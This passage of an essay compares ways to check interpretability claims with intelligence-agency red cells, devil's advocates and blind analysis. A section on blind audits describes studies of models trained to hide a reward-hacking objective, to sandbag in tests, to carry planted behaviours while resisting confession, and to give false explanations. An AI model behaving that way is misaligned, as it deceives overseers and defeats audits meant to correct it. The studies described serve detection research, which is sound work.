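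Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had selected earlier. The groups came from a graph of how Llama 3.1 8B completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. For inputs, the expert's descriptions scored 0.779 on average and the language model's 0.774. For outputs, the expert's scored 0.648 and the language model's 0.812. But the language model's figures are for the best of 20 descriptions, chosen by the same score, which gives it an advantage over a person who writes only one.

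*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions into supernodes, starting with the 50 most influential features and adding the rest in batches. Finally, it merges or removes groups. Annotating a graph of about 80 nodes costs 3 to 6 cents.

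They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In the feature test, a language model was given a description of a supernode and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. In the text test, the model had to pick which five of ten texts activated the supernode's features.

| Who formed the supernodes | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
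| GPT-5 mini, from the top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, from all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The feature test favours the automated method. GPT-5 mini groups features whose descriptions sound alike, and the test then checks whether a language model can match a group to a description. People also group features by their role in a particular graph. The three "Digital" features belonged together because of their initial letter, which their general descriptions might not mention. People may score lower because they used relevant information that the test leaves out. The text test is fairer because it uses texts that activate the features, and the two methods scored about equally on it.

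Patel and colleagues also tried 100 questions like the one about Dallas, where the model has to identify a state or country before naming its capital. Their method found a supernode for this intermediate step in 97 graphs. Of the other three, two contained relevant features that the method had missed, and one contained none. Suppressing the supernodes made the right answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely, so many of them affect the answer.

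### Whether agreement makes a label right

The human and automated labels come from much of the same evidence, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In the capitals test, GPT-5 mini also saw the original question and the model's most likely answers. Any labeller who knows that Dallas is in Texas will expect to find a group for Texas. The method produced no group for the graph with no relevant features, which is mildly reassuring, but that is only one case. Giving GPT-5 mini many graphs with shuffled feature descriptions would show how often it reports the expected step when the evidence is missing.

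Interventions are a better check, and some of ADAG's labels did badly on it. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Without intervention, 28% of its replies contained harmful advice. The table shows how that rate changed when they switched off a group of neurons or doubled its activity. Each test used 50 replies.

| Automatic label | Harmful replies, group switched off | Harmful replies, activity doubled |
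|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label fits the result, since switching off a group that redirects Llama towards safety should make harmful advice more common, and it did. But switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it, the opposite of what those labels suggest. Arora and colleagues think the "urgent medication reminders" group is really involved in following instructions generally. A description can summarise a group's inputs and outputs well and still mislead readers about what the group does.

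People make mistakes of this kind too. Ameisen and colleagues labelled one of Haiku's features "the sum ends in 5" after reading examples of text that activated it. When they plotted its activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Only the first label implies that the feature would also respond to 17 + 28, which equals 45, but this difference had not been obvious from ordinary text.

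An automated labeller given the same text could easily have made the same mistake and matched the researchers' labels perfectly. Addition is a better benchmark than human labels because the full plot shows which label is right. When Patel and colleagues tried their method on arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

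## Red cells and devil's advocates

Researchers could ask a second person to look for a different explanation of a feature instead of asking them to label it too. Intelligence agencies formally assign people to this role. A devil's advocate argues against a particular assessment, and a red cell is a team told to produce alternatives to the prevailing analysis. "Devil's advocate" is the older title and comes from the Catholic Church, where Pope Sixtus V created a post in the late sixteenth century for arguing against proposed saints.

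### The surprise of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and neither Israeli nor American intelligence gave clear warning. Marchio (2023) reprints some of the American assessments in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*. Three days before the attack, a CIA report relayed a Syrian officer's explanation that Syria was massing troops because it feared an Israeli attack. Syria would have moved troops forward whether it meant to defend itself or to attack, so the build-up alone did little to show which it intended. On the day the war began, a CIA bulletin still described a military adventure as "suicidal" for Syria's president.

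Israel's government appointed the Agranat Commission that November. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense Archives' *Agranat Committee*, the commission had to examine the intelligence on Egyptian and Syrian intentions, how analysts had interpreted it, and whether the army was ready. After the war, Israel gave several other agencies their own analysts so that military intelligence, known as Aman, would have competitors. Aman also set up a devil's advocate office.

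According to Kuperwasser's *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), the office's experienced officers wrote papers attacking the assessments of Aman's analysts, and others about sudden changes for the worse that nobody else thought likely. Their memos went straight to the head of Aman and all the major decision-makers. Any ordinary analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo, but few did. Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessments already included the analysts' views. He had run the division that the office criticised, so he may have overestimated how freely people could disagree with it.

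The office was sometimes right. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* gives the example of Hezbollah's anti-ship missiles, about which the office correctly disagreed with naval intelligence. The missiles still surprised Israel in the 2006 war in Lebanon.

INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a 2024 review of a Hebrew history of the office, lists everyday difficulties. The staff were supposed to unsettle the analysts, which strained relations with them. They were far too few to read everything the analysts read. They also struggled to find a specific claim to challenge, because analysts often wrote vaguely or mixed several arguments together. According to the book, the office succeeds when it makes analysts compete over interpretations, even if its own assessments turn out to be wrong. That is a fair standard for a critic, but an office could meet it for years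 without preventing any mistakes.

### October 2023

On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the first surprise, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. The head of the devil's advocate office had warned four times in the previous three weeks that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report described in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were letters to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government.

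Others also warned about Hamas's plan. In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for the American research institute IDA, Hanauer and Connell (2024) quote a signals intelligence sergeant who wrote that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me". Hanauer and Connell conclude that senior officials ignored their analysts, and that listening to them would probably have limited the conflict significantly. In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) blames groupthink, contempt for the enemy and overconfidence in technology for a failure that came despite the decades Israel had spent studying the one in 1973.

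The army published an internal review in February 2025 (Hoover Institution, *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel*, 2025). Herzi Halevi, who commanded the army when the attack happened, called it a preventable failure and asked for a state inquiry (The Jerusalem Post, *Former IDF chief*). Israel still had no such inquiry in October 2026, and critics feared that evidence was being lost (Helm, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, 2026). So it remains hard to say why the letters had so little effect.

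One possible reason is that a warning is weaker evidence when it comes from an office whose job is to disagree. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary analyst would send an urgent warning 60% of the time if an attack were coming and 10% of the time if not. The analyst's warning would then favour an attack by 6 to 1. An office that has to argue against every reassuring assessment would send a warning in either case, so the fact that it sent one is no evidence of an attack. Readers would have to judge the office's arguments instead, and busy readers may not. Even so, four warnings in three weeks may have been unusual enough to deserve attention.

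### Objections in Washington

The Americans considered copying the idea. After the 1973 war, William Colby, then head of the CIA, asked his staff for an automatic way to challenge the consensus. According to Marchio, they spent most of 1974 interviewing senior intelligence managers, most of whom disliked the proposal. Some said playing devil's advocate pushes people towards more extreme positions. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do, other than worry, with an argument that the agencies themselves did not believe. Several thought disagreements should be raised early, among the analysts drafting a paper.

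Richard Shryock, who had led the review of the 1973 failure, thought these critics had misunderstood the purpose. He wanted the challenge to help analysts notice what they had overlooked, and did not particularly want policymakers to see it. The challenger would need different preconceptions from the analysts, but would not need to know more than they did.

The staff study observed that managers preferred the options least likely to change anything. In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed to Colby, as a compromise, that a senior officer act as devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious harm if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

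### Team B

The next challenge came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens who believed that the agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. In 1976 the board persuaded George Bush, Colby's successor, to let outsiders examine the same secret evidence and see whether it supported different conclusions. The agencies' own analysts were called Team A.

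There were three B teams. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) found that the two technical teams, on air defence and missile accuracy, worked well with the analysts and made a constructive contribution. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third, on Soviet objectives, which is the one people usually mean by "Team B". The CIA's record of the *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham among those present. Graham had promoted the devil's advocate idea under Colby.

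The Senate committee concluded that the choice of Team B's members had "predetermined" the result, because they all came from one side of the debate. A critic quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* said the members had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to argue with famous and articulate opponents. Team B also spent much of its time attacking old estimates instead of writing an alternative to the new one, as it was supposed to. Someone also leaked its conclusions to the press.

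Two senators on the committee defended the team. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it natural to choose people who disagreed with the official view, since the exercise was meant to show why earlier estimates had been wrong. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to say which side was right. He argued that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate.

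By Wallop's standard, Team B had a point about the past. Wallop complained that analysts had wrongly predicted, first that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles, and then that it would not substantially exceed it. A comment in the CIA's files, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, calls the team's charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but accepts its central complaint that analysts made too little effort to understand Soviet thinking. *From the Archives* (2025), the National Institute for Public Policy's sympathetic introduction to Team B's report, adds that analysts tended to look at each weapons programme in isolation.

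Team B's own predictions were often too high. In its report, circulated within the government as *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), the team predicted that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual number was less than half that. The team also found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one unnoticed. American analysts later explained the missing weapons in Iraq in much the same way.

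Pipes defended the exercise ten years later in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, which describes how American nuclear thinking had since moved towards the team's position. Moynihan had made a similar point in 1978. But policymakers can adopt a view because it is persuasive or because it suits them, so their adopting it does not show that it is accurate.

Team B was independent of the agencies, had full access to their evidence and had the attention of powerful people, but it still replaced one bias with another. In 2005, the presidential commission on Iraq's weapons recommended formal contrarian analysis but, citing Team B, wanted challengers who would do more than argue for "a harder line".

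### The CIA Red Cell

On 12 September 2001 George Tenet, the head of the CIA, decided to form a group of contrarians, the Red Cell. According to a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, he told the group, "Tell me things others don't," and asked it to make senior officials uncomfortable. Time's *Failures of Intelligence* reported in 2002 that he feared the agency was not creative enough. Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* describes the Red Cell as a small group, mostly of the CIA's own analysts. It began with terrorism and later covered most regions and subjects.

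Unlike Team B, the Red Cell was not supposed to replace the official estimate. According to Marchio, its papers were "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment". That answers the 1974 objection about what policymakers should do with an argument nobody believes, but it also makes the Red Cell hard to assess. A paper that describes a possible event is not necessarily wrong if the event does not happen. Marchio calls the Red Cell a success without giving any measure of success.

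The Red Cell did not prevent the mistake about Iraq. It was a year old when the agencies wrote the 2002 estimate, but they did not use red teams to challenge it. Two Red Cell papers from the days before the March 2003 invasion are now public. Judging by their titles, they discuss what would follow if Saddam Hussein went into exile, not whether he had the weapons.

### Pretending to disagree

Psychologists have tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as someone who really disagrees. In an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, which Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes, each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Participants saw arguments that the researchers had written in advance and attributed to three other people. Two agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. The third either agreed too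 or argued for a high amount. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, and others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases.

Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with further support for their original view. The exercise may therefore have made them more confident but no more open-minded.

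Assigning someone the role of devil's advocate seems to weaken the effect of their dissent, even when they believe what they argue. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. The sincere dissenter produced better results than all three advocates, as measured by the number and quality of the solutions participants proposed.

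In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't properly argue with someone who is playing a part. She also points out that a sincere dissenter can free others to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong.

Assigned critics can still be useful, because the alternative is often no critic. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate's critique than with an expert's recommendation alone. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared two kinds of assigned dissent in 25 groups working on a complicated planning problem. In devil's advocacy, the critic attacks a plan, while in dialectical inquiry the critic also offers a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.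 The groups using devil's advocacy identified better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

These experiments measured thinking, ideas and plans. They did not test whether dissent helps people find the true explanation, which is what a circuit researcher needs to do.

### When a challenge seems to help

Nobody has run a controlled trial of a red cell in an intelligence agency, so we can only draw tentative conclusions from the cases about the conditions for success.

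A challenger needs to be independent of the conclusion as well as the organisation, and Team B was independent only of the organisation. But too much distance makes a challenger less effective. According to its history, the Israeli office worked best when the head of Aman trusted the person running it.

The challenger also needs access to the evidence, and enough time and skill to use it. The contractors who reviewed Iraq's aluminium tubes for the CIA had too little of the evidence and too little time. In *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence*, Claver, who holds that post, warns that devil's advocates will have to acquire the technical knowledge to review complex, data-driven systems.

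Finally, someone must be required to answer objections. The Israeli letters of September 2023 reached the right people, but people can receive a letter without answering it. Wilson's unused 1975 proposal went further, since it would have required written reports to the head of the CIA on the more dangerous disagreements. A duty to reply would plausibly have helped in 2023, but the case cannot prove it.

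### A red cell for a circuit

Interpretability researchers have one great advantage over Team B, which is that they can run an experiment on the thing they disagree about. A red cell could use that advantage as follows:

1. The original team writes down one claim, the prompts it covers, and a result that would make them withdraw it. This gives the red cell the clear target that the Israeli office often lacked.
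2. The team hands over the model, the data, the code and a list of every setting it tried, including those it did not report.
3. The red cell builds the best rival explanation that fits the existing results.
4. Both sides name an experiment on which the explanations disagree, and write down their predictions before anyone runs it.
5. The original team replies in writing, and publishes the result whichever side it favours.

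Suppose a team claimed that Chen and colleagues' chain of three connections identifies who receives the drink in the Mary and John sentence. A red cell could propose that the chain only counts names and suppresses the more frequent one. Both explanations predict "Mary" for the usual sentence, so testing a thousand more like it would not show which is right.

The red cell could add "Mary was tired. Mary was thirsty." at the beginning, so that Mary occurs three times and John still occurs twice.

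| Explanation of the chain | Usual sentence | With Mary mentioned three times |
|---|---|---|
| It works out who receives the drink | Mary | Mary |
| It suppresses the more frequent name | Mary | John |

They should first check that the full model still outputs "Mary" for the longer text. If it does but the chain outputs "John", the original claim is wrong. If the chain also outputs "Mary", the red cell's explanation is wrong, and the red cell should admit this as publicly as the original team would have had to admit its own error. Team B never faced a test of this kind while its report still mattered.

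Nemeth's results suggest choosing a challenger who already doubts the claim, and Team B is a reason not to choose all the challengers from the same rival school. Agreeing on the experiment in advance offers some protection against bias, because a biased challenger can still propose a good test.

The disputes over patching and over the permutation networks already worked partly like this, although nobody appointed the challengers. They sincerely disagreed with the work they challenged and could run their own experiments. But they chose which work to challenge, and nobody was required to answer them.

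Outsiders can't do the same for a closed model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. A red cell would have to work inside the company or get access by agreement, so the company would partly control who challenges it and what they see. A red cell would also take researchers' time away from new work. Wilson's three criteria seem a sensible way to decide when to use one. A feature label in an exploratory paper would rarely meet them, but a claim about a circuit would if a company were relying on it to decide that a model was safe to release.

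## Blind audits, where the answer is known to someone else

A red cell can show that a circuit explanation is wrong, but neither side knows the right answer at the start. Interpretability researchers can set up a test in which someone does. One group trains a network to have a particular mechanism or objective, gives the network to investigators without telling them what was trained in, and scores their findings. Intelligence agencies can't create a real test case for their analysts, such as a country whose weapons programme is known in advance. The closest they have come is invented problems on paper, such as the one about the four tribes.

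### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams of people to find it. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores from whatever grades the model without doing what the scores are meant to reward. They also trained the model to conceal the objective, because a model that revealed it when asked would be too easy to audit. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams investigated without knowing the answer, and three found it.

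Four teams are too few to show how often such audits succeed. With three successes in four, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people can't play again once they know the answer. The game also included no control models with nothing hidden in them, so it could not measure false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include innocent models alongside ones that sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during tests. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five after gaining access to further methods. After the answers were revealed, the researchers tried other techniques, including sparse autoencoders, and some looked promising. They warn that this is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won. Someone who knows which models are sandbagging can keep adjusting a method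 until it gives the right answer.

### Automated auditors

An AI agent can repeat the same audit many times because each run starts with no memory of the last. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, in four ways. They used either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then applied one of two kinds of training against confessing.

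The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it wrote ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
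|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that starts the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

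The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders, which do, gave little benefit for any of the four kinds of training. They did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. But three other tools did better on that model, and it was a favourable case because it was one of the twelve the team had used to develop its tools.

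Some failures came from how the agent used its evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Agents that read the existing transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with transcripts used those questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts. The result therefore partly reflects Haiku 4.5's ability, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same tools. The scoring is also generous, since nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right.

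### When asking would have been enough

An audit can give a tool credit for finding something the auditor could have learned by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test in *Pando* to prevent this. They trained 720 copies of a small Google model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, each by its own hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. A third learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation. An agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict others.

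When the models explained themselves truthfully, reading the explanation worked at least as well as any tool. In the other two groups, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients reflect which facts affect the decision, whereas the other tools mostly reflect which facts are in the text. For example, a feature for the car's colour can be active even when colour doesn't affect the decision.

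They also proved a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in the best possible accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here, I is the information the tool adds about the model's answer, beyond what the agent already has. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss contains about 0.69 nats. A tool that adds 0.005 nats can't raise accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. If the agent has already learned everything about the answer from a truthful explanation, I is zero and no tool can help.

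### Published explanations as the answer key

Developers of automated interpretability systems often lack a planted answer, so they check whether their system reproduces what human experts have published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a system and then examined the published findings they scored it against. They gave their agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, the components of six circuits that people had already analysed, including two for the Mary and John task. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran patching experiments, inspected attention and revised its hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls on average. A second language model compared its descriptions with the experts'.

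The agent's descriptions often matched, but it did no better overall than the same model given one fixed set of results. Haklay and colleagues then found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

The answer key can be wrong. Experts had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. But in 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time, so an agent that rightly doubted the label would lose marks.

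The agent may also have already known the answer. When asked directly, Claude could list the heads in the Mary and John circuit and their roles without running an experiment. Its written analysis gave little hint of this, because it hadn't mentioned recognising the task and still made mistakes. To test whether the agent was relying on memory, the team mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once shuffled results exceeded about 70% of the mixture, so the agent was using the evidence to some extent. At lower levels accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the agent was remembering the answer or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

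As an alternative, they propose a test that needs no key. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The size of the change serves as a distance between the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

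Scores run from −1 to 1, and a good grouping has a high average.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tracking what is in which box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The experts' groups did much better than random ones, so the test detects something real. However, it checks only which heads belong together, so an agent could sort the heads perfectly and still describe every group wrongly. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

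### Networks built around a known circuit

Researchers can get a more reliable answer key by building the circuit themselves. Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, but most of those weights are zero, unlike in a trained network. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to follow such programs. During training, they overwrote both a part of the network and the matching step of the program with values from another input, then penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also overwrote parts of the network that matched no step and penalised any effect on the answer, so that the network could not do the task by another route.

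The collection has 86 small networks, and adding to it is difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried 30 new programs, but 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour, and only eight of the 30 were usable.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of their networks to test methods for finding circuits, scoring each by how well it ranked true connections above false ones. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, clearly beat subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, which relied on circuits found by people, had found no clear difference between the two. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, but a simpler version of EAP-IG did poorly.

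*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods more broadly, on four tasks and five models. Distributed alignment search was best at finding where a model holds a particular variable, and sparse autoencoder features were no better at this than ordinary neurons.

A known circuit can also expose a bad scoring rule. The usual faithfulness score compares a circuit's output with the full model's while replacing the signals from everything outside the circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, swapped some of the connections in known circuits for others. They then compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to see whether the one with the higher score also gave the model's answer more often on new prompts.

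The method often gave a higher score to the worse of two circuits. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, this happened in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs of altered circuits, depending on the network. When the replacements were zeros, it happened in 8.4% to 70.2% of pairs. In one network, the score with zeros was higher for the worse circuit in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, and the worse circuit in those comparisons gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often on average.

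The test on new prompts always used replacement signals from other prompts, so the figures for zeros partly measure a disagreement between the two kinds of replacement. But the known circuits scored at least 97% on that test, so it is a reasonable standard. The problem also affects ordinary research. When circuits found in language models by four common search methods were compared in pairs, the score ranked the worse one higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, even when the replacement signals came from other prompts. A better search would not fix this, since researchers would still use the score to choose among the results.

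### Hiding the result from the analyst

Researchers who study an ordinary model have no planted answer, but they can hide their own results from themselves until they have finished making decisions. Physicists call this blind analysis. Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* describes an early case from 1932, when Frank Dunnington was measuring a property of the electron. His calculation depended on an angle in his apparatus, which he asked his machinist to make close to 340 degrees but not exactly. He learned the true angle only after finishing the rest of the analysis. Until then he couldn't calculate the answer, so he couldn't adjust his analysis to get the one he expected.

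This protects against small choices that all lean the same way. Klein and Roodman imagine a search that starts with 2,500 events and applies ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90%. If the physicists tune each rule so that it keeps just 1% too many of the events that look like a discovery, the excess, in standard deviations, is

(1.01¹⁰ − 1) × √(2,500 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 3.1

That would look like a promising signal. Blinding also stops researchers from hunting for mistakes until the result looks right and then stopping.

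Physicists on the KTeV experiment hid their result behind a secret number C and a secret choice of sign:

number shown = (+1 or −1) × true result + C

A circuit researcher could do the same. Suppose ablating a proposed circuit lowers the preference for "Mary" by 1.2 points, the secret sign is −1 and C is 3.5. The researcher sees 3.5 − 1.2 = 2.3. If she then replaces activations with averages instead of zeros and the true drop grows to 1.5, she sees 2.0. She knows that the choice matters but not whether it helps her claim, so she has to choose on other grounds. A colleague would also have to keep the raw outputs from her, as physicists on another experiment had to disguise their graphs because the answer was visible in them.

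MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis. In a Stanford News (2015) interview, MacCoun distinguished it from a double-blind drug trial, in which patients and staff don't know who got the drug. In blind analysis, a computer hides the results from the people analysing them by adding noise or a bias, or by scrambling labels. The researchers can do more analysis after the results are revealed but must label it "post-blind".

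Blinding has drawbacks. One physicist recalled concentrating so hard on reducing background noise that his team missed a signal they could have seen "on the first day". Klein and Roodman suggest leaving part of the data open, which would have revealed a signal that large. They also warn that their techniques don't work when people identify signals by inspecting events one at a time. Researchers do similar work when they label a feature from example texts, but they can use decoys for blinding, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did when they hid from annotators which sets of sentences were random.

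### Preregistration

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the results. It prevents researchers from presenting an idea they had afterwards as a prediction. A public registry also makes it harder to hide a failure, which is why leading medical journals require registration for clinical trials.

MacCoun and Perlmutter, whom Christensen quotes in a blog post, think preregistration is too restrictive on its own. Researchers can't foresee every decision or programming error, so they end up making some choices after seeing the results. Blind analysis hides the results while they make those choices. But it doesn't stop them from inventing a new hypothesis once the results are revealed, so the two methods work best together.

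Circuit researchers have to explore a model before they have anything to register. Cell biologists make a similar objection, and Everyday Scientist's *The Case for Preregistration in Cell Biology* (2026) argues that preregistration is practical for them anyway. A circuit study could separate the two stages like this:

1. Explore freely on some of the prompts, and lock away the rest, including a sentence template and a set of names that nobody on the team has used.
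2. Register the circuit, the predicted effect of ablating it, the random circuits for comparison and the result that would count as failure.
3. Have a colleague run the ablations on the locked prompts and disguise the scores.
4. Fix bugs and settle the remaining choices using the disguised scores.
5. Reveal the scores, publish them whatever they are, and label any later analysis "post-blind".

The locked prompts test whether the circuit works beyond the examples that suggested it. The disguise matters when researchers make choices such as which prompts to exclude because the full model gets them wrong. Neither precaution would help with a misleading method. If a patch works through a pathway that is normally idle, it will probably also work on the locked prompts. Klein and Roodman make the same point about physics, where blinding doesn't fix a faulty instrument.

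We have little direct evidence of how much these methods help. Klein and Roodman found that past measurements of several particle properties were closer to the averages published before them than to the modern values. Bias would produce this pattern, but so would an error shared by everyone using the same technique. MacCoun and Perlmutter want researchers to test blinding and preregistration as they would any other treatment.

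### Are planted mechanisms like natural ones?

The main objection to planted answers is that they may differ from what a network learns by itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention this concern about artificial networks with known circuits, and people who build such tests share it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations, which could make their models too easy to audit. Taylor and colleagues think deliberately trained sandbagging may be harder to detect than accidental sandbagging.

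The way researchers plant a behaviour affects how often an audit succeeds. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours using different kinds of training. Averaged across tools, their agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark that used only the easiest kind would have made several tools look much more useful.

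Gupta and colleagues reply that their networks set a minimum standard, since a method that fails on a small network with one task is unlikely to succeed on a large one. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about their hidden rules. The argument holds as long as the planted mechanism is easier in every way that matters, but it may not be. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because of the special training, and that this could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods might do better on an ordinary network.

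Failures are more convincing when they recur across different designs. Sparse autoencoders added little in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, Zhong and colleagues' work on hidden rules, and Mueller and colleagues' search for variables. One quirk of planting is unlikely to explain all three.

Researchers can also score predictions about an existing model, without planting anything in it. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition on olympiad mathematics. Entrants predict whether a model that has solved a problem will still succeed when the problem is altered. The organisers know the answer because they have run the model on the altered versions, and they keep the 30 test problems secret. This works on large models that nobody has modified, but it rewards correct predictions whether or not anyone has found the mechanism. In early trials,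 where guessing would score 50%, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations reached 58%, and one that used only signs of the model's confidence reached 69%.
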